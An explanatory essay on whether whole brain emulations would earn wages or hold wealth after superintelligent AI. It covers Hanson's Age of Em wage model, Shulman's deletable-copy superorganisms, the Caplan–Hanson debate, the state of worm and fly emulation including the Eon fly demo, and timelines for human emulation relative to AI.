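# Would copies of human brains still matter economically after superintelligence?

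## What is a brain emulation, and what would make one economically relevant?

A whole brain emulation, or emulation for short, would be software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain's owner would. Science fiction usually calls making one "uploading". Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even made a faithful working copy of the worm brains that neuroscientists have mapped in full. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap, is the standard early research treatment.

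Economists took an interest in brain emulations because anyone with enough computers could copy a worker who runs on one. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson expected such copies to fill most jobs if they arrived before human-level AI. Other writers expect AI built for the work to do it better and more cheaply, leaving the copies without paid work. Which view is right depends on costs and wages, but both sides agree on what an emulation is.

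### From a brain to a running program

Researchers would first record neurons firing in living brains, using implanted electrodes or microscopes that pick up fluorescent markers, to learn how the cells respond to their inputs. Mapping comes after death and destroys the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section under an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron through the stack, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses (the junctions where one cell signals to another). A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses, and lets researchers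 label particular proteins.

Modellers then write equations for the neurons and synapses, use the recordings and the map to set their parameters, and run the whole network. They connect it to a simulated or robotic body and compare its activity and behaviour with the original's.

An emulation needs both a map of the brain's wiring, called a connectome, and equations for how its neurons behave. A connectome shows that one neuron feeds another, but electron microscopy captures very little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly the second neuron reacts. The standard cautionary example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, yet there is still no good emulation of it. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), attributes this to missing activity data, since the best recordings cover about half of the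 worm's neurons, for a few minutes, in animals that cannot move. Zanichelli and colleagues think complete recordings of human brains will stay out of reach for the foreseeable future, so they propose studying small animals to learn how structure determines function, and then applying those rules to a human map.

Good equations without a map of a particular brain would produce a generic brain of the right species rather than a copy of an individual's. Schons expects the first human models to be generic because researchers will have to pool data from many people. Such a model might learn as people do, but it would not start with knowledge that people have to learn, such as contract law.

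Emulation does not seem to require a theory of how brains produce intelligence. Hanson compares it to porting a program to a new machine, which requires knowing the language of the code but not how the program works. The comparison depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. It holds that below some level of detail, perhaps the synapse or the concentrations of chemicals inside a cell, the finer events make no functional difference and a simple rule can replace them. If no such level exists, they concede, emulation is infeasible. An informal poll at their 2007 workshop put the necessary detail somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the cell's metabolic chemistry. Nobody has since narrowed this wide range by experiment in a human brain.

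The model also has to change as it runs. Brains learn by strengthening, weakening, growing and pruning synapses, which neuroscientists call plasticity. If the software kept every synapse as it was on the day of the scan, the emulation could reason for a while with what it already knew, but it would forget anything new once the neural activity carrying it died away. It would be like a patient with severe amnesia. An employer could restart such a copy for each short, self-contained task and leave it written notes. (Language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, also mostly run with fixed internal connections, but they can compensate by taking in the whole record of a job as text. An emulation with fixed synapses would have to read that record at roughly human reading speed.) But most jobs require lasting learning. Hanson points out that people learn most of a job by watching and working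 with colleagues, and his economic analysis relies on copies that can master new trades. Zanichelli and colleagues include full plasticity, with growth and pruning, in their conditions for a "minimal brain emulation".

### Emulation, designed AI and imitation

Sandberg and Bostrom formally define "emulation" more strictly than "simulation". Let *x*(*t*) be the state of a brain at time *t*, and *I* its input. The state changes by a rule *f*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and a second rule *g* turns the state into output, *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). Another system simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces nearly the same outputs. It emulates the brain if its state also changes by the rule *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

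Taken literally, the definition is too strict, because brains probably contain chaotic dynamics that would make two runs from almost identical states drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise. By this standard, the copy only has to do something the original might well have done. Fidelity here means how closely an emulation matches the thought and behaviour of the person copied.

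Engineers build and train designed AI to do tasks, and it doesn't have to copy anyone's brain. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) explains why this matters economically. An emulation has to reproduce everything relevant that the brain does, including whatever suits cells but not computers, whereas the designer of an AI can use any algorithm that works. Schons compares aeroplanes with birds. An aeroplane flies without feathers, and a language model can finish a person's sentence without anything resembling that person's neurons.

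A language model prompted or trained to answer as a given person would is harder to distinguish from an emulation, because it talks like a copy of the person but is built like any other designed AI. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a model trained on a diary. Such a model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but the diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

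This argument rests on information and hasn't been tested, because nobody has an emulation to compare with the imitation. Records richer than a diary would presumably produce better imitations, and plenty of paid work may never require the childhood memory. An employer who wants letters in the style of a retired partner could be satisfied with an imitation that costs the same as ordinary AI. Good imitations would therefore be cheap substitutes for emulations and weaken their economic prospects.

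### What running on a computer adds

An emulation could do desk work much as a remote employee does. Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ*, on Cold Takes, describes a virtual office where the emulation uses a virtual screen and keyboard to answer email and join video calls. The emulation could also learn to operate a robot for physical work.

The operator of an emulation could also save its complete state, stop it, and restart it later or in another city, which is impossible with a biological worker. Loading the saved state onto a second machine would create two workers with the same skills and memories, who would diverge as their experiences did. Raising and training a person takes two or three decades, and Sotala cites a 2010 American estimate that the first eighteen years alone cost $216,000 to $252,000. A copy would be ready to work as soon as somebody supplied the hardware. Sotala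 also reports a more disturbing suggestion, that an employer might save a worker in a rested and motivated state, delete the running copy when it tired, and load the rested one again.

An emulation's speed is adjustable too, within limits. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. Their claim is about digital minds in general, and a detailed copy of a brain may be among the slowest kinds. They also cite Hanson's estimate that doubling the speed takes almost twice the hardware, up to speeds well above human speed. A faster emulation would therefore finish the same work sooner, at about the same cost.

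Designed AI is also software, so its owners can copy, pause, save, speed up and slow down a trained model just as they could an emulation. Copying helps explain how an emulation might undercut a biological human, a person living in an ordinary body, but it gives nobody a reason to hire an emulation rather than a designed AI. That reason would have to come from what the scan carried over: a particular person's skills and memories, their values, or other people's attachment to them.

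### Superintelligence

Bostrom's 1990s essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 call to prohibit its development, describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and lists human economic obsolescence among the concerns about them. Both definitions roughly describe AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.

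As of December 2026, AI falls short of that but is getting close to parts of it. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics. They are less reliable at open-ended research, such as inventing a new method, than at tasks whose results a computer can check.

### Four tests of economic relevance

People who disagree about whether emulations would "matter economically" often have different things in mind. Four tests keep them apart.

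- An emulation passes the wage test if it earns more than its running cost, which is what it costs to keep it operating for an hour of its own working time. If that hour takes 60 dollars of computing and employers will pay 40, it fails.
- Emulations pass the income test if, as a group, they receive a noticeable share of world income, from whatever source.
- The ownership test asks whether an emulation holds assets of its own, such as shares, land or computers.
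- The influence test asks whether its choices affect what the economy produces, whether it makes them as a customer, an investor, a manager or a voter.

Almost any combination of these results is possible. A dozen emulations of celebrated surgeons might each earn a high wage without noticeably changing world income. Billions of copies might each earn barely more than their hardware costs and still, as Sotala notes, control a great deal of wealth as a group. A stolen copy forced to work as a slave, which Hanson worries about, would earn its holder many times its running cost but own nothing and decide nothing. An heir who leaves every decision to an AI manager and spends little has assets but hardly any influence.

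For the larger question, the most important case is a mind that fails the wage test but passes the ownership test, as pensioners do now. A mind that costs *c* a year to run and earns nothing can keep going indefinitely on assets of *c*/*r*, where *r* is the yearly return after inflation. At a 4% return, it needs assets worth 25 times its yearly running cost. Hanson made the same point about people who never become emulations. He argued that competition from copies would lower their wages but raise the total value of everything that can be owned, so a person with a broad spread of assets could "stop working, yet get richer and richer". But people would need to have bought those assets beforehand, including shares in the firms that lend to emulations, and he thought many might fail to do so and later ask politicians for help. Shulman and Bostrom observe that redistribution becomes a matter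 of life and death for someone with neither a competitive wage nor assets.

### Setting consciousness and identity aside

Philosophers have not settled whether an emulation would feel anything, or whether it would be the same person as the one whose brain was copied. The economic question can be addressed without settling either, because an employer pays for the work. Sandberg and Bostrom list three separate achievements at the top of their scale of success: an emulation that can fill a human role, such as a job; one that has conscious experiences like the original's; and one that is a continuation of the original person. They say that filling the role does not appear to depend on any strong metaphysical assumptions. Cold Takes holds that accurate emulations would be conscious, but that the case for their productivity would be "pretty unchanged" if they were not.

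Identity still matters legally, mainly under the ownership test. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or a second instance of the old one, but a court would soon have to decide. An emulation treated as the person who was scanned would keep that person's house and shares. One treated as a new person would start with nothing, and one treated as software would itself be an asset owned by someone else.

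## Why did some economists expect emulations to take over most work?

In a 1994 essay in the magazine Extropy, Robin Hanson supposed that designing a mind from scratch might be one of the hardest engineering problems. Computers as powerful as a brain could then arrive long before anyone knew what program to run on them. Copying an existing brain would avoid this problem. Hanson applied ordinary labour economics to the period when the only software able to do a person's whole job would be a copy of a person, and anyone with a spare computer could make another.

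### One lawyer, many copies

Hanson gives the example of an emulated contract lawyer when someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care either way about having a copy around, so she considers only whether the copy would find its life worth living. She agrees if a contract lawyer's wage would cover the copy's computer and some minimum standard of living. She might agree even if the copy started out in debt for its hardware, as long as the wage also covered the repayments.

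Suppose, with invented numbers, that a copy earns $50 an hour and costs $5 an hour to run, ignoring any need for rest. The copy and its lenders share the remaining $45, so lenders pay for more copies. As more lawyers look for work, the wage falls to $30, then to $10. At $10 a new copy still earns twice what it costs, so lenders keep adding copies until the wage reaches $5. Economists call a supply of labour elastic when a small rise in the wage brings in many more workers. The supply of this lawyer's labour is so elastic that her wage stays near $5 however much demand for contracts grows. By then, biological lawyers have left because they can't live on $5 an hour. The profession is larger than before, and copies of this one lawyer make up a large fraction of it.

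The example assumes that factories can produce computers at a steady price. If hardware is scarce, according to Shulman (2010) in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, people keep making copies until the rent of a computer rises to meet the falling wage. The two might meet at $12 instead of $5. The copy would be no better off, because the extra $7 would go to whoever owns the hardware.

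A standard production function gives the same result for a whole economy. Let output be *Y* = *AL*<sup>*a*</sup>*K*<sup>*b*</sup>, where *L* is labour, *K* is capital and *A* is the level of technology. The wage is what one more unit of labour adds to output, *aAL*<sup>*a*−1</sup>*K*<sup>*b*</sup>. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies this equation to designed AI. With *a* between 0 and 1, more labour means a lower wage. If *a* is two thirds and capital stays fixed, a thousandfold increase in labour cuts the wage tenfold, but the total wage bill still rises a hundredfold. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) even expects the share of all income paid for work to rise. But workers on such wages would spend most of their pay on hardware.

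Most people would presumably refuse to be copied on these terms. Hanson replies that a few willing people are enough, provided there are too many of them to agree to keep wages high. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he breaks the wage for a job into the cost of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete. The training cost per copy soon becomes trivial, since a $2 million course spread over a million copies adds only $2 per copy. Workers in a trade with no emulations yet would therefore be protected only until somebody paid to train one.

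The 1994 essay describes some limits on how fast and how far copies would take over work. A family of copies might limit its own numbers to keep its price up, much as a software company does. Copies that all think alike could do badly in creative work, and without good robot bodies they would threaten programmers' jobs well before janitors' jobs. Hanson also expects lenders to seek out capable people who will work for very little, because they are the most likely to repay. Over many rounds of copying, those people's values would come to dominate. He doesn't expect the copies to live as poorly as possible, though, because leisure that keeps a worker productive covers its own cost.

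### Work in *The Age of Em*

Hanson expects almost all wages to be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time a thousand people have been scanned and programmers have found about a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. Extra pay for talent would mostly disappear, because the most gifted worker would be as easy to copy as any other. In a passage of the book quoted on the economics blog Econlib, he concludes that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now, since lawyers would no longer cost more.

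Hanson expects most of the wages to go to copies of roughly a thousand people, the ones best suited to the work, though in 1994 he thought a few dozen might fill almost every job. He calls all the copies of one person a clan, and in his book's introduction he describes clan members as being as able and driven as Olympic medallists and heads of state. They would work perhaps twelve hours of each day as they experience it.

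In the book, a typical emulation runs about a thousand times faster than a biological human. Because hardware costs rise in proportion to speed, the lawyer would then cost $5,000 per hour of clock time, but still $5 per hour that she experiences. Employers would match speed to the job. Managers and programmers would run fast, while an emulation steering a supertanker could run slowly.

Hanson expects this economy to double in size about every month, compared with about every fifteen years today. His main reason is that factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines, whereas today there are soon too few people to use extra machines. The one-month figure comes from two rough calculations. The first uses 3D printers, some of which can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks.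 The second extends a historical pattern. In a talk on the book, Hanson gives doubling times of about 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 for farmers and 15 for industry. Another jump of that size would bring the doubling time down to roughly a month.

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, calls this the book's "single craziest claim". In his review on Econlib, he lists zoning, regulation and natural resources among hundreds of likely bottlenecks. In a later rejoinder, *The Age of Em* on Bet On It, he puts the odds of monthly doubling at one in a million even if emulations exist. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and to industry.

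Two past jumps are weak evidence for a forecast, and a printer is much simpler to reproduce than the mines, chip factories and power stations needed to make and run a computer. Caplan's one-in-a-million estimate is also weakly supported, since it isn't based on a calculation. The argument about wages requires only that someone can supply the hardware for another copy for less than the copy would earn, so it doesn't depend on monthly doubling.

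In this scenario, biological humans earn no wages and live on their investments. The era might last only one or two calendar years, which a typical emulation would experience as thousands of years.

### Copies willing to be deleted

Rest is expensive for emulations whose wages barely cover their hardware. An emulation that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen has to pay for twenty-four hours of hardware with eight hours' wages. If hardware costs $5 an hour, it needs to earn $15 for each hour worked. A copy that starts the day rested, works eight hours and then ends needs only $5. Hanson told io9 that this saving is so large that most workers would be short-lived copies, called "spurs" in the book. He expects them to see ending as something like forgetting an afternoon. A copy that didn't want to end could perhaps retire instead, running so slowly that it cost almost nothing.

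Shulman considers how much more a group of emulations could produce if every member were willing to be deleted for the group's sake. He calls such a group a superorganism. It could start every short task with a copy saved at a moment of peak concentration, then delete that copy when the task was done. Because people's output varies a great deal with tiredness, distraction and boredom, he thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. For a longer job, the group could save a copy after it had read the background material, then divide the rest of the work into short tasks.

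He expects larger gains from experiments. The group could teach a million copies by different methods, keep those that learned best, and delete the others before the next round. It could also test changes to the emulation software, equivalent to drugs or brain surgery, knowing that most changes would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. Emulations that cared about their own survival would prefer to escape.

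Competition would then drive self-interested emulations out of work. Suppose again that hardware rents for $5 an hour. A self-interested emulation completes one piece of work in that hour and a member of the superorganism completes two, so the group can sell each piece for $2.50 and cover its costs. At that price the self-interested emulation earns $2.50 an hour and can't pay its rent. Shulman argues that when wages are this close to running costs, even a modest advantage lets one lineage outbid the others for computers. A government could ban the practice, but with economies doubling in weeks, a country that allowed it might soon overpower one that did not.

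To suggest that some people would volunteer, Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives. He concedes that the machine leaves a successor, whereas a deleted worker leaves other copies that are more like siblings. Still, a handful of suitable volunteers would be enough, just as a handful of people willing to accept low wages would be.

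The logic is sound if the productivity gap is real, but "severalfold" is a guess extrapolated from research on tired human workers. The method also suits some jobs much better than others. In a comment under Caplan's review, Hanson points out that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers, and that knowledge is lost if a copy is deleted at the end of each task. Shulman's ideal worker starts afresh for each task, doesn't object to deletion and puts up with endless experiments, but an engineer building designed AI can aim for those traits directly, without first finding a human who has them.

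### Caplan's robot-like workers

Caplan reaches a similar point by considering who would be copied. In much of *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts emulations' behavior by analogy with how people tend to behave in similar situations, since emulations are copies of people. But Hanson also expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asks why they wouldn't pick the most robot-like people available, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve without complaint. If they did, the analogies would mostly fail, and the practical difference between emulations and AI in general would be "modest", as he writes in a summary on Econlib.

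He also expects owners to hold emulations as slaves. He argues that research on motivation finds threats of little use because it studies workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, produced a bomb quickly.

Hanson's first reply is that past workers have varied greatly without becoming alien. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week on average, yet analogy with people today still helps to explain them. His second and stronger reply, in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, is that the best available evidence about highly productive emulations is the most productive people alive, and the ones he knows are nothing like robots. He had reviewed dozens of articles on productivity for the book and found none that favoured robot-like or tortured workers in modern jobs. On slavery, he adds in Overcoming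 Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment for their copies or have to be killed against their will.

Caplan first said that at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong if employers copied robot-like people and enslaved them. He then checked claims from five random pages and lowered his figure to 80%. Hanson counted Caplan's verdicts again and got 63%, or 31% without the disagreements about robot-like workers. These figures measure only how far the two economists agree.

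Hanson has the better evidence on torture, since Caplan offers only one striking case. It is less clear who is right about personality. Workers who put in twelve-hour days and volunteer to end after a short task already fit much of Caplan's description. Today's most productive people are also an imperfect guide, because their employers could never choose from edited copies.

Wages fall to the cost of running a copy whether the copies are spirited or docile, because both kinds cost the same to add. But if Caplan is right, employers want skill and obedience, and have no reason to care whether these come from a scanned brain.

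### The cheapest substitute for a person

Hanson compares emulations with biological workers. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he argues that once emulations are cheap "they are cheaper than human workers", and that since they can do nearly anything a human can, they take the jobs. This follows only if nothing else does the work more cheaply. In a reader comment on one of Caplan's Econlib posts (2016), Mark Bahner doubted that anyone would run self-driving cars with copies of the world's best taxi driver.

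Hanson openly assumes that emulations will arrive before human-level AI. In his 1994 essay, the era of uploads ends when human-level AI arrives "at competitive hardware costs". In *The Age of Em*, he assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations appear, and he treats faster AI progress only as a variation on the main scenario. His evidence was an informal poll of veteran AI researchers, who, he told io9, typically said their own subfields had come five to ten per cent of the way to human level in twenty years. At that pace, the rest would take two to four centuries. Given what AI agents can already do, the estimate looks badly wrong.

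Hanson has since left more room for designed AI. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects AI to cause the next great jump in growth, perhaps as emulations "but perhaps also in more alien forms". But he has not dropped the original scenario. He gave a 2026 talk at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico under the book's title, *The Age of EM*, and has argued that emulations would keep some jobs alongside AI.

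The contract lawyer's wage depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose designed AI can do an hour of her work for $1 of computing. Its owners will add copies for as long as clients pay more than $1, so the same process that cut her wage from $50 to $5 will cut it to $1, which is less than the $5 an hour it costs to run her.

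## Would emulations arrive before or after superintelligent AI?

If emulations arrive well before designed AI can do the lawyer's job, the copies and their lenders have time to start firms and buy assets before they face that competition. If designed AI arrives first, her first copy looks for work when clients already pay only $1 an hour for contracts. The copy then needs some advantage over AI from its first day, and it has had no earlier years of higher pay in which to save.

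Damon Binder expects AI to arrive first. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong, Binder predicts human-level AI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, while the forecasts for human emulation start in the 2040s. The memo was posted under the username djbinder, whose Effective Altruism Forum profile lists a career matching the one on AI Frontiers' author page for Damon Binder, a senior researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

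### Worms, flies and pieces of mouse brain

Neuroscientists have finished wiring maps of the roundworm and the fruit fly, but nobody has turned either map into an emulation. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, tries to build the worm from its ion channels up to its muscles. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the project has electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels and uses values from other species for the rest. Signals pass from the simulated neurons to the body but not back. The model crawls, but it doesn't follow smells, seek warmth or learn. BAAIWorm, from 2024, feeds the body's movements back to the neurons, and it zigzags much as a real worm does. But Binder points out that it can't learn either, because its synapses never change, and that it doesn't represent any individual worm.

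One experiment helps explain why a complete map of the worm's wiring has not been enough to emulate it. Researchers used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head one at a time, recorded the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

Work on the fruit fly is more encouraging. Its brain has about 140,000 neurons, and in 2024 a group at Berkeley built a model that includes all of them, each following a very simple rule for when to fire. When the researchers fed sugar signals into the model's taste neurons, the resulting activity roughly matched recordings from real flies. They also used the model to identify neurons involved in feeding and grooming. Wiring evidently determines much of what a fly does. But Schons notes that most of the virtual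 brain was silent during the feeding test, and that the model did not fly, court or learn. The maps are still improving. In September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026), Google and the Janelia research campus released one with more than 166,000 neurons from an adult male.

Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains in detail. The largest detailed map of mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole brain, and includes about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. A similar piece of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people have fully checked the tracing of 104 of them.

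A team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also run most AI). Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. MRI cannot show individual neurons, so the team estimated the wiring from a scan of one member's head. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. Computers can therefore hold a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but this one would have none of that person's memories.

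### Eon's fruit fly

In early March 2026, the San Francisco startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and ate banana while dots representing its brain flickered beside it. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Eon Systems lists Hanson and Sandberg among its advisers.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how the demonstration worked. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust settling on the antennae, switched on particular sensory neurons in the Berkeley brain model. The model ran for 15 milliseconds, and software then turned the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body into an instruction such as "turn left" or "groom". Eon's team had picked these neurons by hand. Ready-made controllers in NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body built by other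 researchers, carried out the instruction. The movement changed what the fly sensed, and the cycle repeated.

NeuroMechFly's controllers could already make its simulated fly walk and groom. A real fly coordinates its legs with about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord, and Eon simulated none of them. A three-line script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Eon acknowledged many of these limits a few days later in a technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The company called the fly "still very much a work-in-progress" and the visual activity on screen "somewhat decorative".

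Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded with a kind of control experiment. Her team connected a simulated worm's nervous system to the virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network might do the same if connected to the body this way. Philip Shiu, who led the Berkeley work and is now Eon's head of engineering, agrees that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly". Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, had warned the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Hanson reposted Hayworth's comment.

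Andregg's defence is that uploading comes in degrees, but by that standard the Berkeley model was already a partial upload before Eon worked on it. Brunton's result means that a walking body is very weak evidence about the brain connected to it. The result doesn't discredit the Berkeley model, which its makers had compared with recordings from real flies. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* proposes harder tests, such as whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a fly's, even when the fly is doing nothing, and whether the copy has an individual's memories.

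Employers of human emulations would need tests like these too. A seller could use a language model to cover the gaps in a bad copy of the lawyer, and the two together might draft good contracts. The employer would then be paying for a brain simulation while the language model did the work.

### Forecasts for a human brain

Schons forecasts that an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a young zebrafish's, could come within three to eight years for about $100 million. If that works, a first convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these numbers optimistic. Costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, which could delay it almost to 2100. He also assumes that mapping will get cheaper,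 since he estimates that the first human wiring map alone would cost around $100 billion at current prices.

Isaak Freeman, a co-author of the 2025 report on the field, has given a much shorter forecast of under ten years, with $10 billion and 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That number of chips is not far from Schons's estimate of 20,000 GPUs for a human brain made of the simplest model neurons, and the budgets are also fairly close. The larger disagreement seems to be about how fast people can do the biology.

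Whether emulations arrive first depends partly on how much detail is needed to emulate a large brain. A reader commenting on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that in a worm each neuron has a specialised job, whereas in bigger brains neurons are more interchangeable and small errors matter less. Artificial neural networks, similarly, keep working when engineers round off their numbers or delete some of their connections. Another reader replies that those errors are mostly independent and tend to cancel out, but an error in the rule that every neuron follows would not. For example, a tiny dose of LSD slightly alters signalling across the whole brain and changes behaviour enormously. The reply seems right that these shared errors are the most dangerous kind, although researchers might notice one that large in a small dish of neurons, long before anyone emulated a whole brain.

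Even Schons's late-2040s date may not apply to a copy of the lawyer, since he expects the first human emulation to be generic rather than a copy of a particular person. Binder thinks the forecast also assumes fixed synapses, which would rule out lasting learning. That is doubtful, because Schons says any viable emulation must include changes in wiring.

More money could bring forward the arrival of emulations. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and Binder puts the field's funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. Binder thinks spending on the scale of AI's would make a real difference but probably won't happen before human-level AI arrives. A field this small also couldn't use a billion dollars quickly, because new laboratories take years to staff and equip.

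### The delay after human-level AI

Once AI is good enough, it could speed up emulation research by tracing neurons through the images, designing experiments and writing simulation software. It might make the tracing almost free. Schons doubts that such gains would multiply through a long chain of physical steps. Binder estimates how long those steps would take if human-level AI arrived tomorrow and superintelligent AI soon removed every non-physical obstacle.

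The first step is to learn the rules by which neurons respond and change. Scientists already have good equations for what a neuron does over milliseconds. They know much less about how synapses change over hours and days because nobody can look at the same synapse twice. The microscopes that can resolve one destroy the tissue. One solution is to grow many neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and destroy some at each of several times to see what has changed. Each batch of neurons needs one to three months to mature. Using one batch to find the rules and another to check them would take three to six months, and using three or four batches would take six to twelve. Nobody knows how many measurements are necessary. Binder estimates that a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

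The researchers would then test the method on at least one mouse, which takes another two to four months. They could skip the mouse, but the scan destroys the brain, so they couldn't go back to record an important protein they had missed. And a copy with slightly wrong rules for learning might be recognisable as the original person but have a different temperament and way of learning, like someone who had spent years on a drug.

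The human scan takes two to four months more, including several weeks for chemical preparation. Binder estimates that imaging a whole human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes that combine two existing methods, and that doing it in three months would take about four times as many. These figures are rough, and the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendix behind them.

| Step | Shortest estimate | Longest estimate |
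|---|---|---|
| Learning the rules of neurons | 3 months | 12 months |
| Testing on mice | 2 months | 4 months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2 months | 4 months |
| Total | 7 months | 20 months |

Binder's very optimistic estimate is about six months, slightly less than the steps add up to, but Binder says more than a year is realistic. Molecular simulations might replace most of the lab-dish experiments, though Binder would still want at least one batch of real neurons as a check. A cautious team might also test monkeys before people.

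A superintelligence might find a completely different way to scan a brain. Binder doubts it, because the scanner has to collect petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of information from structures about 15 nanometres across, spread through more than a litre of tissue. But Binder admits to not having looked very hard for alternatives, so the six-month minimum is less certain than the rest of the estimate. A longer delay is easier to imagine, because the timetable assumes that someone will immediately spend about $10 billion on emulation, when the same money could buy more AI.

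An international ban on more capable AI could still let emulations come first. A ban that took effect before human-level AI would have to last for decades, according to Schons's forecast. One that took effect just afterwards would have to last for the year or so it would take to build an emulation with AI's help. If that ban had a one-in-twelve chance of collapsing each month, it would have about a 35% chance of lasting a year. Binder gives the world a 10% chance of being able to agree on a ban, even if emulations turned out to be useful for making AI safe.

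### Hanson's ten doublings

Hanson instead expected emulations to arrive long before human-level AI. Some readers of *The Age of Em* accepted that emulations might come first but thought ordinary AI would follow within hours, making the era too short to study. Hanson answered by measuring progress in doublings of the economy. The middle of his range for human-level AI was three centuries, or twenty doublings at one every fifteen years. If emulations arrived after ten doublings, ten would remain. An economy of emulations might double every month, but he expected AI research to speed up only as much as everything else, so all ten doublings would still have to happen before human-level AI arrived.

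Hanson's critics imagined a million of the best AI researchers, each running a million times faster than a person, finishing three centuries of research in a tenth of a second. Hanson replied that each emulation would cost at least a million times as much as one running at human speed. The team would cost as much as a trillion ordinary workers, and the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford it. He added that measured research progress seems to rise with roughly the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many people make progress only ten times faster. He allowed that studying emulated brains might speed up AI research in particular, but by less than a factor of two, which would leave at least five doublings.

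These are good replies to the critics, but they depend on AI starting out centuries away. The book appeared a decade ago, which is two thirds of a doubling at fifteen years per doubling. Hanson's estimate implies that AI should have covered about a thirtieth of the distance to human level since then. Instead, it already matches skilled people in parts of programming and mathematics. AI has progressed far faster than the economy, so the size of the economy is a poor guide to when AI will reach human level. Even if it were a good guide, the gap between emulations and human-level AI would now be very short. Suppose emulations appeared today and human-level AI were ten years away at ordinary growth rates. An economy doubling every month would complete those two thirds of a doubling in about twenty days.

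The length of the era also depends on whether it is measured in calendar time or in an emulation's experience. Ten monthly doublings take ten calendar months. Hanson counted them as at least a thousand years of experience for a typical emulation, which requires it to run about 1,200 times faster than a person. Binder thinks hardware limits mean early emulations could reach only about five times human speed. At that speed, ten months would feel like about four years.

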